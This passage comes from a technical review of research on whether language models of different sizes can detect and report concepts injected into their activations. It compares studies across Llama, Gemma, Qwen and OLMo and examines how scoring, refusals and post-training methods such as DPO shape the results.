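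He scores the answers by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counted as half. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model that always answers the same way also scores 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. Across 11,216 pairs of runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was about 0.5007. An equivalence test puts any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

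Other results show that the test could have detected an ability if the models had one. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report this kind of intervention, and it was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs with directions it hadn't seen. A linear classifier given the ordinary models' activations told altered runs from sham ones 95.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. The activations therefore contained information about the intervention, but the ordinary models' answers didn't reflect it.

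The tight bound on the effect is less informative than it seems, because a model that always gives the same answer will produce one however sensitive it is. In the comparison of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed on every scorable altered run and every scorable sham run. But its confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 without one. Scored by confidence, the AUROC was 0.647 (95% interval 0.577 to 0.719). As with the yes–no gap, a graded measure detected a response that the written answers did not show. Ferrara chose this model because it had the largest of eight such estimates, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

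Ferrara also compared each intervention with a random perturbation at the same place in the network. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38.0% of runs with the random perturbation, compared with 6.7% for the intended intervention and about 4.5% for the sham. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B also reported a change more often with the random perturbation. He interprets this as a response to disturbance, not to the particular object he altered. The finding of no detection therefore applies only to the intended interventions. A general push toward "yes" could explain the random-perturbation results just as well, and he didn't rule it out by asking unrelated factual questions as a control.

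This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, whose models reported injections about as often with random directions as on clean trials. But they injected at a single token in the first few layers of each model, while Ferrara altered the stream at layer 16 and required his models to answer in a fixed format. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

Ferrara also asked the models which layer he had changed. In 967 of 1,184 trials they said they couldn't name one, and they guessed a number in only 88. This doesn't conflict with the high scores on sentences. A model can compare the numbered sentences in its prompt and pick the odd one out, but nothing in the prompt corresponds to layer 16. Even a model that could tell an early injection from a late one would still need to know how its own layers are numbered.

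## Comparing models of different sizes

Llama 3.1 8B can locate an injection, so a model doesn't need hundreds of billions of parameters to respond to one. Finding the smallest model that responds requires giving the same test to models of several sizes. Hahami and colleagues did this most directly, with six open models from two families, and concluded that introspection emerges reliably at 2 to 3 billion parameters.

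### Llama and Gemma from 1 to 26 billion parameters

The Llama models have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the Gemma-4 models have 2, 4 and 26 billion. The researchers tested every third layer of each model at six injection strengths, then compared the models using each one's best combination of layer and strength. When the models had to locate the injection among five sentences, Llama 1B did no better than chance (20%), Llama 3B was right about 65% of the time and Llama 8B about 88%. Among the Gemma models, accuracy rose most clearly with size when they had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection of an abstract concept. The 2B model was right about 85% of the time, the 4B model about 90% and the 26B model about 95%, where chance was 50%.

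The study's only evidence for a size threshold is that Llama 1B failed. The smallest Gemma in the study has 2 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results whether a 1-billion-parameter Gemma would fail too. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet also used five sentences and found that accuracy rises above chance at about 1 billion parameters.

The paper's peak scores are also inconsistent. In a harder version with ten sentences, Llama 3B and Llama 8B both scored 100% at their best settings. A model that picks the right sentence out of five only 65% of the time shouldn't be perfect with ten. The two runs used different strengths and sets of concepts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference in scores. Because both models scored 100%, these scores also can't show any gap between them.

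Llama 1B's best accuracy in the ten-sentence version was 15.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. If each setting had 500 answers, as the paper's evaluation protocol implies, a model that guessed would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 15.4% in even one of the roughly 24 settings. So Llama 1B may have a weak ability to locate injections, in which case the ability probably doesn't begin at 2 billion parameters.

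Averaged over all settings, the three Llama models' scores rose with size, from 9.6% to 14.4% to 16.8%. These averages are hard to interpret because they mostly reflect how many settings work, which depends on whether the chosen strengths suit the model. For example, Llama 3B has 28 layers, so testing every third layer at four strengths gives 40 settings. A model that was perfect in two of them and guessed in the other 38 would average 14.5%.

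The averages for strength comparison are 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the researchers swap the strengths and ask again, a model that ignored the injections would score exactly 50%. Lower scores mean that either the models often chose the weaker injection or the scoring counted some answers as wrong for another reason. Three fine-tuned copies of the 8B model score exactly 10.0% on both tasks, which suggests a problem with the scoring. The rise from 30.2% to 44.1% is not evidence that larger models are better at picking the stronger injection.

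It is also unclear whether to measure the size of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma by its total parameters or by its active parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 4 billion. Hahami and colleagues treat it as the largest Gemma because its total count gives it more capacity. By active parameters, however, it is the same size as the 4B model, and size would not explain the improvement from 90% to 95%. The choice also affects other comparisons, since Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than Gemma3-27B, which uses all of its parameters.

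### Two tests of the same six Qwen models

Qwen2.5-Instruct comes in more sizes, and two blog posts report tests of the same six, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Introspection at scale* covers 24,600 trials with four concepts (silence, fear, celebration and ocean). The prompt asks whether the model notices anything unusual about its processing, and a reply passes if it reports noticing something and identifies the concept. *Same size, different mind* covers 216 injected trials per model, with six concepts. It injects each concept at a single layer, 60% of the way through the model, with a strength of twice the raw concept vector. Its grader accepts only coherent replies that name the concept.

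| Parameters | Passed, *Introspection at scale* | False positives, same post | Said yes after injection, *Same size, different mind* | Coherent replies, same post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 56.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.5B | 26.1% | 38.9% | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| 3B | 33.9% | 5.5% | 17.6% | 86.1% |
| 7B | 39.8% | 8.5% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| 14B | 42.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 89.4% |
| 32B | 15.9% | 64.6% | 47.2% | 94.4% |

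In the first test, the pass rate rises steadily with model size up to 14B, then drops sharply. In the second, no model named the concept, and the share of "yes" replies rises and falls with no pattern across sizes. With no successes in 216 trials, the true naming rate at each size is very probably below 1.4%.

Refusals cause most of the collapse at 32B. When a model replied that as an AI it has no thoughts, the judge in the first test counted the reply as a failure, even on a control trial. The 32B model refused on about 64% of control trials, so nearly all of its "false positives" are refusals. Without them, it passed 20.8% of injected trials and had 0.8% false positives, a net rate of 20.0%, which is still below the 3B model's 28.4%.

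Leaving out refusals also biases the remaining trials toward strong injections, which suppress refusals. The 32B model refused on 58% of injected trials at strength 1.5 and never refused at strength 8. The post also leaves out refusals for the 1.5B model, which changes its net rate from −12.8% to +13.2%. It does not do so for the 0.5B model, which refused about as often. The same correction would raise the 0.5B model's net rate from −34.8% to between about −21% and −6%, depending on how its refusals divide between injected and control trials, and the curve would begin less steeply.

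The prompt also affects the curve. A follow-up post, *The introspection gap*, tested the 32B model with five prompts and found net rates without refusals ranging from 3.9% to 38.6%. The post compares the best of these with the 14B model's 41.1% and concludes that the larger model nearly matches it. But the 14B figure comes from the default prompt alone, so the comparison favors the 32B model. Testing every size with all five prompts would show whether a different prompt also raises the 14B model's rate.

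The second test uses the same injection strength at every size, which creates a different problem. At that strength, 94% of the 32B model's replies were coherent, but almost none of the 0.5B model's were. The two smallest models had little chance to report anything, so their scores of zero are almost no evidence about whether they can detect injected concepts.

The remaining disagreement, from 3B to 14B, probably comes from what counts as naming the concept. *Introspection at scale* quotes replies that describe heaviness after a "fear" injection and a sense of quiet after "silence". If the judge accepted such descriptions, some replies could have passed only because the injection influenced the text. "Silence" was by far the easiest concept, with an average net rate of 66% across the 3B, 7B and 14B models, compared with 17% for "ocean". A model asked to look inward may describe stillness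 even if the injection has little effect.

### Small and mid-sized models from other families

Among models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, the test procedure seems to matter more than small differences in size. In an early attempt, *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) injected each concept at a single token in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Before any fine-tuning, the model detected 1.2% of injections and answered correctly in 0.4% of trials, and it claimed an injection in 6.7% of trials without one. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) ran Anthropic's original procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, which named the injected concept 20% of the time, as often as Opus 4.1.

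The 8-billion-parameter Llama's 20% may come more from the injection itself than from the model noticing anything, because Anthropic's procedure keeps the injection on during the reply and the same model showed no net signal in the yes–no test. If a model this small did notice injected concepts as often as Opus 4.1, that would be strong evidence against a size threshold.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects in six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Each model was shown a plain grey image and asked what it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was. The researchers scaled each injection by the length of the residual stream vector and used 50 concepts to choose the injection layer and strength for each model.

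They then repeat the injection with a prompt that doesn't mention injected thoughts and asks only for the first word that comes to mind. Gemma3-27B gave the concept word in 31.3% of trials when asked about thoughts, compared with 3.3% when asked for any word, so the injection making the word more likely can't be the only reason Gemma names it. Qwen3.5-4B named the concept more often when asked for any word (21.3% of trials) than when asked about thoughts (0.7%). Qwen3.5-35B also did worse when asked about thoughts (6.0% against 10.7%). Size can't explain Gemma's ability, since the largest model in the comparison lacks it.

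### The studies side by side

The table below lists the main open-model results in rough order of size. It includes *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the LessWrong replication in which Llama 405B never passed. Multiple scores in a row follow the order of the models. *Introspection or entropy?* shows detection rates for its 14 models in a bar chart, so its row gives only the scores stated in the text.

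| Study | Models | Task | Score | Chance or false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | Find the injected sentence among five | At most 20%, 65%, 88% | 20% |
| Hahami and colleagues | Gemma-4 2B, 4B, 26B | Pick the stronger of two injections | 85%, 90%, 95% | 50% |
| *Introspection at scale* | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | Report and identify the concept | 21.5%, 26.1%, 33.9%, 39.8%, 42.4%, 15.9% | 56.2%, 38.9%, 5.5%, 8.5%, 1.4%, 64.6% |
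| *Same size, different mind* | The same six | Name the concept | 0% at every size | 0% |
| Fonseca Rivera | DeepSeek 7B | Report a single-token injection | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| Ferrara | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | Report a changed computation | AUROC 0.5007 | 0.5 |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama 8B, Gemma-3-12B | Find the injected token among ten, or answer "none" | 54.5%, 44.3%, 66.0% | 10% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, LLaVA 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL 8B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen3.5-35B | Report an injected thought | 2.7%, 30.0%, 61.3%, 8.7%, 44.7%, 28.0% | At most 1 in 151, except LLaVA (28) and InternVL (150) |
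| *Introspection via localization* | Gemma3-27B | Find the injected sentence among five | 98% | 20% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | Detect an injection | 38.2% | 0% |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Gemma3-27B | Detect an injection | 10.9% | 0% on normal trials, 48.5% on gaslight trials |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B base | Find the injected sentence among nine | 89.6% | 11% |
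| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 70B, Qwen2.5 72B | Detect a past injection, with the document | 69.6%, 37.9%, 88.6% | 50% |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | 14 models, 1B to 235B | Detection shift minus factual shift | Mean +0.013 | 0 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 405B | Detect an injection | 53.9%, 31.7% | 0 of 30, 0 of 50 |
| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Llama 405B | Detect and name the concept | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |

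The newest models in this comparison are Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the open models released in late 2026.

Accuracy at locating an injection comes closest to improving steadily with model size. It rises across the three Llama models, and Godet found a general rise across his models below 32 billion parameters. But in the test by Zou and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen did better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so a difference between families can outweigh a doubling in size. Accuracy at comparing injection strengths rises across the three Gemma models, while the Llama models' average accuracy doesn't get above chance.

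Verbal detection shows no such pattern. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that two models with 8 billion parameters detected 61.3% and 8.7% of injections, rates that span almost the full range of the study's results. Among the larger models, Llama 405B detected fewer injections than Qwen3-235B. In *Introspection or entropy?*, the detection-minus-factual score is lower for Qwen-32B than for Qwen-1.7B, though the starting gaps affect that comparison.

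No measure rises steadily with model size both within and across families, and the increases within a family are based on few sizes. Three scores unrelated to size would be in ascending order by chance one time in six. The Llama and Gemma results together are less likely to be due to chance, but the Gemma figures come from the task and concept set where Hahami and colleagues found the clearest trend.

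### How a smooth trend can look like a threshold

A model's response to injection could grow gradually with size and still seem to appear suddenly, because a "yes" in a written reply depends on the yes–no gap in a very uneven way. Suppose that with an injection the gap is −8 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and each tenfold increase in size adds 2. If N is the number of parameters in billions, then

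g = −8 + 2 · log₁₀(N)

A researcher who asks each model 100 times at temperature 1 would then expect these results:

| Parameters | Gap | P(yes) | Expected "yes" answers in 100 | Chance of no "yes" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | −8 | 0.03% | 0 | 97% |
| 10B | −6 | 0.25% | 0 | 78% |
| 100B | −4 | 1.8% | 2 | 16% |
| 1,000B | −2 | 11.9% | 12 | Under 0.001% |

The researcher would probably report that the ability is missing at 1 and 10 billion parameters and emerges somewhere near 100 billion. But each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor of about 7.4. At temperature 0, all four models would always say no, and the apparent threshold would move to 10,000 billion parameters, where the gap reaches zero.

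In real models, the gap without an injection varies widely and doesn't follow size. In the data behind *Introspection or entropy?*, the gap on the detection question without an injection is −15.5 for Qwen's 8B model, −25.1 for the 14B and −2.4 for the 32B. Detection rates for these three models would therefore mostly reflect how strongly each one favors "no" without an injection.

Localization accuracy doesn't depend on how readily a model says "yes", but it can still jump suddenly when the effect of an injection grows gradually. Suppose that in a five-sentence test, the model's favourite number leads the other four by 3 logits, and an injection adds b to the logit of the injected sentence's number. If b is 1 or 2, the model always gives its favourite number and scores 20%. If b is 4, it is always right. Four models with b equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5 would therefore score 20%, 20%, 100% and 100%.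 The rise from chance in Llama 1B to about 65% in Llama 3B could come from a similarly gradual increase in b. Researchers could check by subtracting each number's logit in a run without an injection from its logit in the run with one, and reporting b directly.

Strict scoring can also make detection seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size, because a reply must be coherent, claim a detection and name the concept. If each requirement is met 20% of the time in a small model and 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in three larger ones, and the three are independent, then 0.8%, 6.4%, 21.6% and 51.2% of replies meet all three. The success rate for each requirement rises by 20 percentage points from one model to the next, but a small study would find almost no passes in the smallest model and many in the largest.

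The opposite mistake is to see gradual improvement when each concept has a sharp threshold. Suppose each concept goes from never detected to always detected at a particular model size, and these sizes are spread between 1 and 100 billion parameters. The average detection rate over 50 concepts would then climb smoothly. This is worth checking because Gemma3-27B detects some concepts almost every time and others never. Results for individual concepts at each size would reveal such thresholds.

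### What would show a real absence

Before claiming that models below some size lack an ability, researchers must specify what is missing. It may be that no information about the injection reaches the place where the model answers, or that the information gets there but doesn't affect the answer.

Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify which of nine sentences had received an injection from OLMo 3's residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In an early checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time, and the model's own answers were nearly as accurate.

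The probe even worked on the untrained 32B network, whose weights were random. It found the injected sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A transformer passes along traces of an injection whether or not it has learned to use them. In a separate test with no question about injections, random networks carried a trace of a strong injection 256 tokens after the list of sentences (21.5% against 10.9% without an injection).

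A successful probe on a model with 1 billion parameters would therefore not show that the model can detect anything. A failed probe would be more informative, since a model can't report information that never reaches its answer. Even then, the information might be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. The early OLMo checkpoint is the best available example of a model that has the information but doesn't answer correctly. But the researchers scored only the number with the highest logit, so they could have missed a smaller shift toward the correct number.

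To test for such a shift, researchers would have to measure changes in the logits. To rule one out, they would have to show that any effect is below a limit they set in advance. For a yes-or-no question, they should measure the excess shift, which is how much more the detection gap rises than it does in matched controls. If the excess shift varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, testing 100 concepts would give an average with a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 logits. An average of 0.1 would then rule out an average excess much above 0.4, which counting "no" answers could not do. The average could hide a few responsive concepts, so the researchers should also retest the most responsive ones on new trials.

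The injection must also be strong enough to have an effect. In its first run, the *Same size, different mind* experiment found no detections in any Qwen model, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where other researchers had found an effect. The controls without an injection and with random vectors also gave zeros, and the judge passed a test with an ideal report. These checks did not reveal that the injections were 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's. The author discovered this by measuring how much the injection changed the next-token probabilities. The KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged, was 0.012 for the concept vector and 0.009 for a random one, so the injection had barely changed the model's output. With a stronger injection, the Coder model named the concept in 5 of 216 trials. A study that claims a model cannot detect injections should report the KL divergence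 for each model size, at several layers and strengths, and run the whole procedure on a model that is known to respond.

A null result in one small model wouldn't establish a size threshold, because the effect could be too small to measure at that size. Researchers would need to test at least four sizes from one family, using several prompts. Suppose the excess shift is 4 logits at 32 billion parameters and 3 at 8 billion. If the shift grows smoothly, by 1 logit for each fourfold increase in size, it should be about 2 at 2 billion parameters and 1 at 0.5 billion. If there is a threshold between 2 and 8 billion, the shift should be about 0 at both smaller sizes. A margin of 0.3 logits is small enough to tell these cases apart. Finding the same break in a second family would make it less likely that the cause is specific to one developer's models.

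If a model can't detect injected concepts in these tests, that result would apply only to the model as its developer released it. A model of that size might still learn the task, as Llama 1B did when Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned it.

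## Separating size from training

Open models of different sizes rarely differ only in size. Even the three Llama models that Hahami and colleagues compare come from two releases, Llama 3.2 for the 1B and 3B models and Llama 3.1 for the 8B model. When a larger model detects more injections, the cause may be its extra parameters, its pretraining data or how its developer trained it as an assistant.

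Comparing versions of a single model holds size constant. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. These all have the same number of parameters and layers, so a real difference in detection between them must come from training. Lindsey's helpful-only Claude models share a production model's pretraining and allow a similar comparison, but outsiders can't repeat it.

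### Gemma and OLMo at successive stages

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares the base and instruct versions of Gemma3-27B, with injections at layer 37 in both. The base model answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not a concept was injected. The discrimination score (detection rate minus false-positive rate) was −2.7 points for the base model and +38.2 for the instruct model at strength 4. Post-training therefore added about 41 points without changing the model's size. Among the Qwen models in *Introspection at scale*, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters added about 13 points, on a different test.

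The base and instruct models also differ internally. Gate features keep the model's answer at "No". In the instruct model, the most influential gate is very active when nothing is injected and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. In the base model, this pattern is weak, and two other gates don't show it at all. Post-training seems to have created most of this mechanism, or at least greatly strengthened it.

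The base model's failure is less clear than the instruct model's success. The researchers gave it the conversation as plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant", and a model that only continues text may treat this as a story in which the AI says yes. The judge also counted garbled replies as "no". If injection garbled 10% of the base model's replies and raised the "yes" rate among the rest from 42% to 46%, the detection rate would still be about 41%, so a small response to injection could be hidden in these figures.

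OLMo-3.1-32B allows a finer comparison because its developer publishes a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The model first learns to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trains on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other (preference training). Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then produces the final instruct model. The researchers tested every checkpoint on Lindsey's 50 concepts. At layer 25 and strength 4, the discrimination score was −11.5 after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after preference training, the first stage at which false positives fell to about zero.

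A negative score probably reflects garbled replies again. Suppose a model would answer yes 40% of the time with or without an injected concept, but injection garbles 28% of its replies. It then answers yes on 28.8% of injected trials and 40% of controls, for a score of −11.2. If it learned only to answer no every time, its score would rise to zero without it detecting anything. So about half of OLMo's 21-point improvement could come from losing its false positives, and only the 9.8 points above zero are evidence of detection.

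### Why the contrast between answers seems to matter

OLMo's preference training uses direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each prompt, the method takes a better answer and a worse one, and compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. Write B for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better answer above the reference model's, and W for the same amount for the worse answer. Training then minimises

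loss = −log σ(β · (B − W)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the function that turned the yes–no gap into a probability, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the answers move apart. Before training, B and W are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the better answer by 4 and lowered the worse one by 6, then B − W is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. If training has instead lowered the better answer by 4 and raised the worse one by 6, the loss is 1.31. Supervised fine-tuning has no counterpart to W, because it doesn't teach the model which answers to avoid.

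To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers trained copies of OLMo's supervised checkpoint on the same 5,000 general-purpose pairs, changing one thing at a time.

| Further training of the supervised checkpoint | Discrimination score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with better and worse swapped at random | +0.6 |
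| DPO with better and worse swapped in every pair | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the worse answers | −16.2 |

Every method that consistently favoured the better answer over the worse one produced discrimination, and none of the supervised methods did. DPO also worked when the researchers applied it directly to the base model, though less well (+8.4). The subject of the answer pairs mattered less. Scores stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 when the researchers left out any one of eight subjects, such as code or science. Training on a single subject gave scores from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual text.

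The effect is real but narrower than it looks in the table. DPO with β at 0.5 instead of 0.1 scored −0.3. On Gemma's base model, the best of three settings reached +4.6, less than a fifth of the way from the base model to the released instruct model. The researchers suspect that Google's post-training includes stages or data they can't reproduce. Even the OLMo copy trained with standard DPO reported detecting a concept and named it on only 7.0% of injected trials.

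The team did not find out why the contrast helps. It may teach the model a firm default answer, which an injection can disturb. Anthropic staff, including Lindsey, co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on the Claude study. But the OLMo checkpoints, the preference pairs and the team's code are public, so other groups can repeat the runs.

Post-training can also hide detection, since weakening the models' learned tendency to refuse raised it.

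### A single trained vector

The same team trained one vector to help Gemma's instruct model detect injected concepts. They added this vector to the output of one layer's MLP on every trial, whether or not a concept was injected. Training changed nothing else in the model. It used 400 concepts and 8,000 examples, in which the correct reply either reported an injection and named the concept or denied that there was one.

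On 100 new concepts, the best vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7 points, with no false positives. Since no rate can exceed 100%, detection without the vector was at most 25.3% in this test, below Gemma's usual 38.2%.

The trained vector has only 5,376 entries, in a network of 27 billion parameters. It is identical on injected and control trials, so it can't distinguish them by itself. The rest of the network must do that, and must have been able to before the vector was added. The researchers conclude that the vector lowers the threshold for reporting an injection and makes the model's style more assertive.

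This is strong evidence that Gemma's ordinary replies understate what it can detect. It is weaker evidence about models that detect nothing, because Gemma's instruct model already detected some injections. Training the same kind of vector on Gemma's base model and on instruct models of 1 to 8 billion parameters would test whether the result extends to them.

### Teaching small Llama models to locate an injection

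Hahami and colleagues trained the Llama models on the ten-sentence localization task itself, adjusting each model to make the correct sentence number more likely. They randomly varied the injection layer and strength and tested on concepts left out of training. The scores below are averages over all tested layers and strengths, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
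|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 51.0 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 20.3 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 11.5 |

Training reversed the order of the models. The choice of training layers explains much of this reversal, which might otherwise suggest that small models learn the task more easily. During training, the researchers drew the injection layer from layers 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 for every model, but they then tested every third layer of each model. Llama 1B has 16 layers, so its training covered every tested layer. Training covered only 6 of the 10 tested layers for Llama 3B and 6 of 11 for Llama 8B. If all three models had reached 60.6% at the layers they trained on and guessed at the others, their averages would have been about 61%, 40% and 38%. These differences account for roughly three quarters of the actual gap between the smallest model and each of the larger ones.

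The evidence that the skill transfers is weaker. Hahami and colleagues report that Llama 1B's average score for picking the stronger of two injections rose 22 points, from 30.2% to 52.2%, without training on that task. But guessing scores 50%, so the trained model performed at about chance. The 52.2% also came from a copy trained on both localization and naming the concept. The copy that scored 60.6% on localization reached only 47.8%.

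Llama 1B's score on strength comparison, in its best setting, rose from 49.9% to 100%. This would be good evidence of transfer if the scoring were not in doubt.

Hahami and colleagues conclude that even 1-billion-parameter models contain what introspection needs and only lack the right training signal. The gain from training shows that a model of this size can learn to locate injections, so 1 billion parameters are not too few for the task. It doesn't show whether the model had any such ability before training. Rubin and colleagues' probe worked even on a random network, so a detector can be trained to succeed even when the network it reads has learned nothing. Hahami and colleagues could check whether this explains their result by giving a randomly initialised Llama 1B the same training and measuring how much of the gain remains.

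### Teaching models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven instruct models to say whether a concept had been injected and to name it. They injected at the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. In half of the training examples about injection, they injected a concept vector and the model had to report it. In the rest, the model had to say no because they had injected nothing, random noise, or a concept other than the one the prompt suggested. They tested each model on 121 new concepts at four injection strengths.

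| Model | Parameters | Detection before | Detection after | Concept named after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek | 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ | 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |

No trained model gave a false positive on 125 control trials, so the true rate is very probably below 2.4%. In the two families tested at two sizes, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, the larger model learned better. Size did not predict performance well across families, since Qwen 7B did about as well as Llama 70B and twice as well as Llama 8B. Llama 8B may be able to do better, as it scored 88% at about the same depth in a separate test of injection layers.

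The trained models detect a particular kind of vector more than they detect tampering in general. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts with other recipes and gave them the same length, detection depended on how closely each new vector aligned with the training recipe's vector. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of vectors from the training recipe and 96% from two closely related recipes, but only 1% of those built from a principal component and none of the random directions. The result for random directions is expected, because training had taught the model to answer "no" to noise.

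Training also damaged Gemma's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the trained changes to 90% of their size kept detection at 100% and raised the scores to 58.0% and 33.2%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Part of the mechanism nevertheless existed before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted a formula that predicts how an injected vector changes the last layer. It worked almost as well in Gemma without the training (a cosine of 0.79 with the true change) as with it (0.83). But the change predicted for the untrained model did not trigger a detection when they added it to the trained one. They conclude that training redirects a process that already carries the injected vector through the network, so that different concepts end up near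 one shared direction that leads the model to answer "yes".

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Training changes a model's weights, so a model that succeeds afterwards may have gained the ability during training. In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Another group of researchers tried this with Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Olmo3-7B. On each turn of a conversation, they injected a concept while the model read the user's message. The earlier replies gave the right answers, and the model had to write the last reply itself, for a concept that had not appeared in the examples.

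In one task, the model had to say whether the injection was at an early, middle or late layer. All five models beat the one-in-three rate of guessing once they had enough examples, and Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect. In another task, the model had to classify the injection's strength as low, medium or high, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B were nearly perfect. These two also chose sensible labels for strengths that weren't in the examples. The researchers measured strength relative to the strongest injection at which each model could still do simple arithmetic, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare than a raw scale does.

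Qwen3-8B judged both layer and strength better than Olmo3.1-32B, which has four times as many parameters. The researchers concluded that model family matters more than size.

They also had the models act on an injection without reporting it. The model had to add two numbers, then double the result only if it detected a particular emotion, such as anger. Both Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B learned to do this and ignored other injected concepts. Performance varied by emotion, and Gemma did much better with anger and joy than with fear or disgust.

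These results show that the information is available to the model's existing weights, which a probe cannot show. The objection to the localization tests also applies here, because a model could succeed by reading the user's message as angry or odd. All five models have at least 7 billion parameters, so the test leaves out the sizes at which untrained localization seems to fail.

### Was the ability already there?

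These results may mean that training reveals an ability the model already had. If so, a little training should be enough, the model should do well on kinds of injection it wasn't trained on, and it should show some of the ability before training. Gemma3-27B fits this interpretation, since one constant vector at least tripled its detection rate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also fits, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues greatly raised its probability of answering "yes" after an injection by changing only the prompt.

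Alternatively, training may install the ability. In that case, a model should succeed mainly on examples like those it was trained on, and training should change the network internally. This better fits the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, which missed vectors unlike those in training. It also fits Llama 1B, which did not beat chance on average when comparing strengths. The base version of Gemma3-27B is similar, since most of the gate mechanism developed in post-training.

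The base version of OLMo 3 32B was good at locating an injected sentence in Rubin and colleagues' test, but OLMo-3.1-32B could not usefully detect injections in a yes-or-no test until it had preference training. Pretraining can apparently leave a model able to locate an injection, while reliably answering whether one occurred takes further training. The two tests use different settings, so confirming this would require running both on the same checkpoints.

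The two interpretations have different consequences for the claim that detection is absent below some size. If training reveals an existing ability, a small model that fails as released may only need a better prompt or some other small adjustment, so its failure is weak evidence for a threshold. In that case, the logits should show a weak response before any training. If training installs the ability, Llama 1B lacked it as released, and a threshold can exist. But that threshold would be the size at which ordinary training happens to produce the ability, and a developer could move it by changing the training recipe.

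Under either interpretation, 1 billion parameters are enough to learn localization. It has not been shown that a model this small can learn to report injections in words, as the smallest model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained has 7 billion parameters.

### Does Claude's post-training explain the Llama 405B result?

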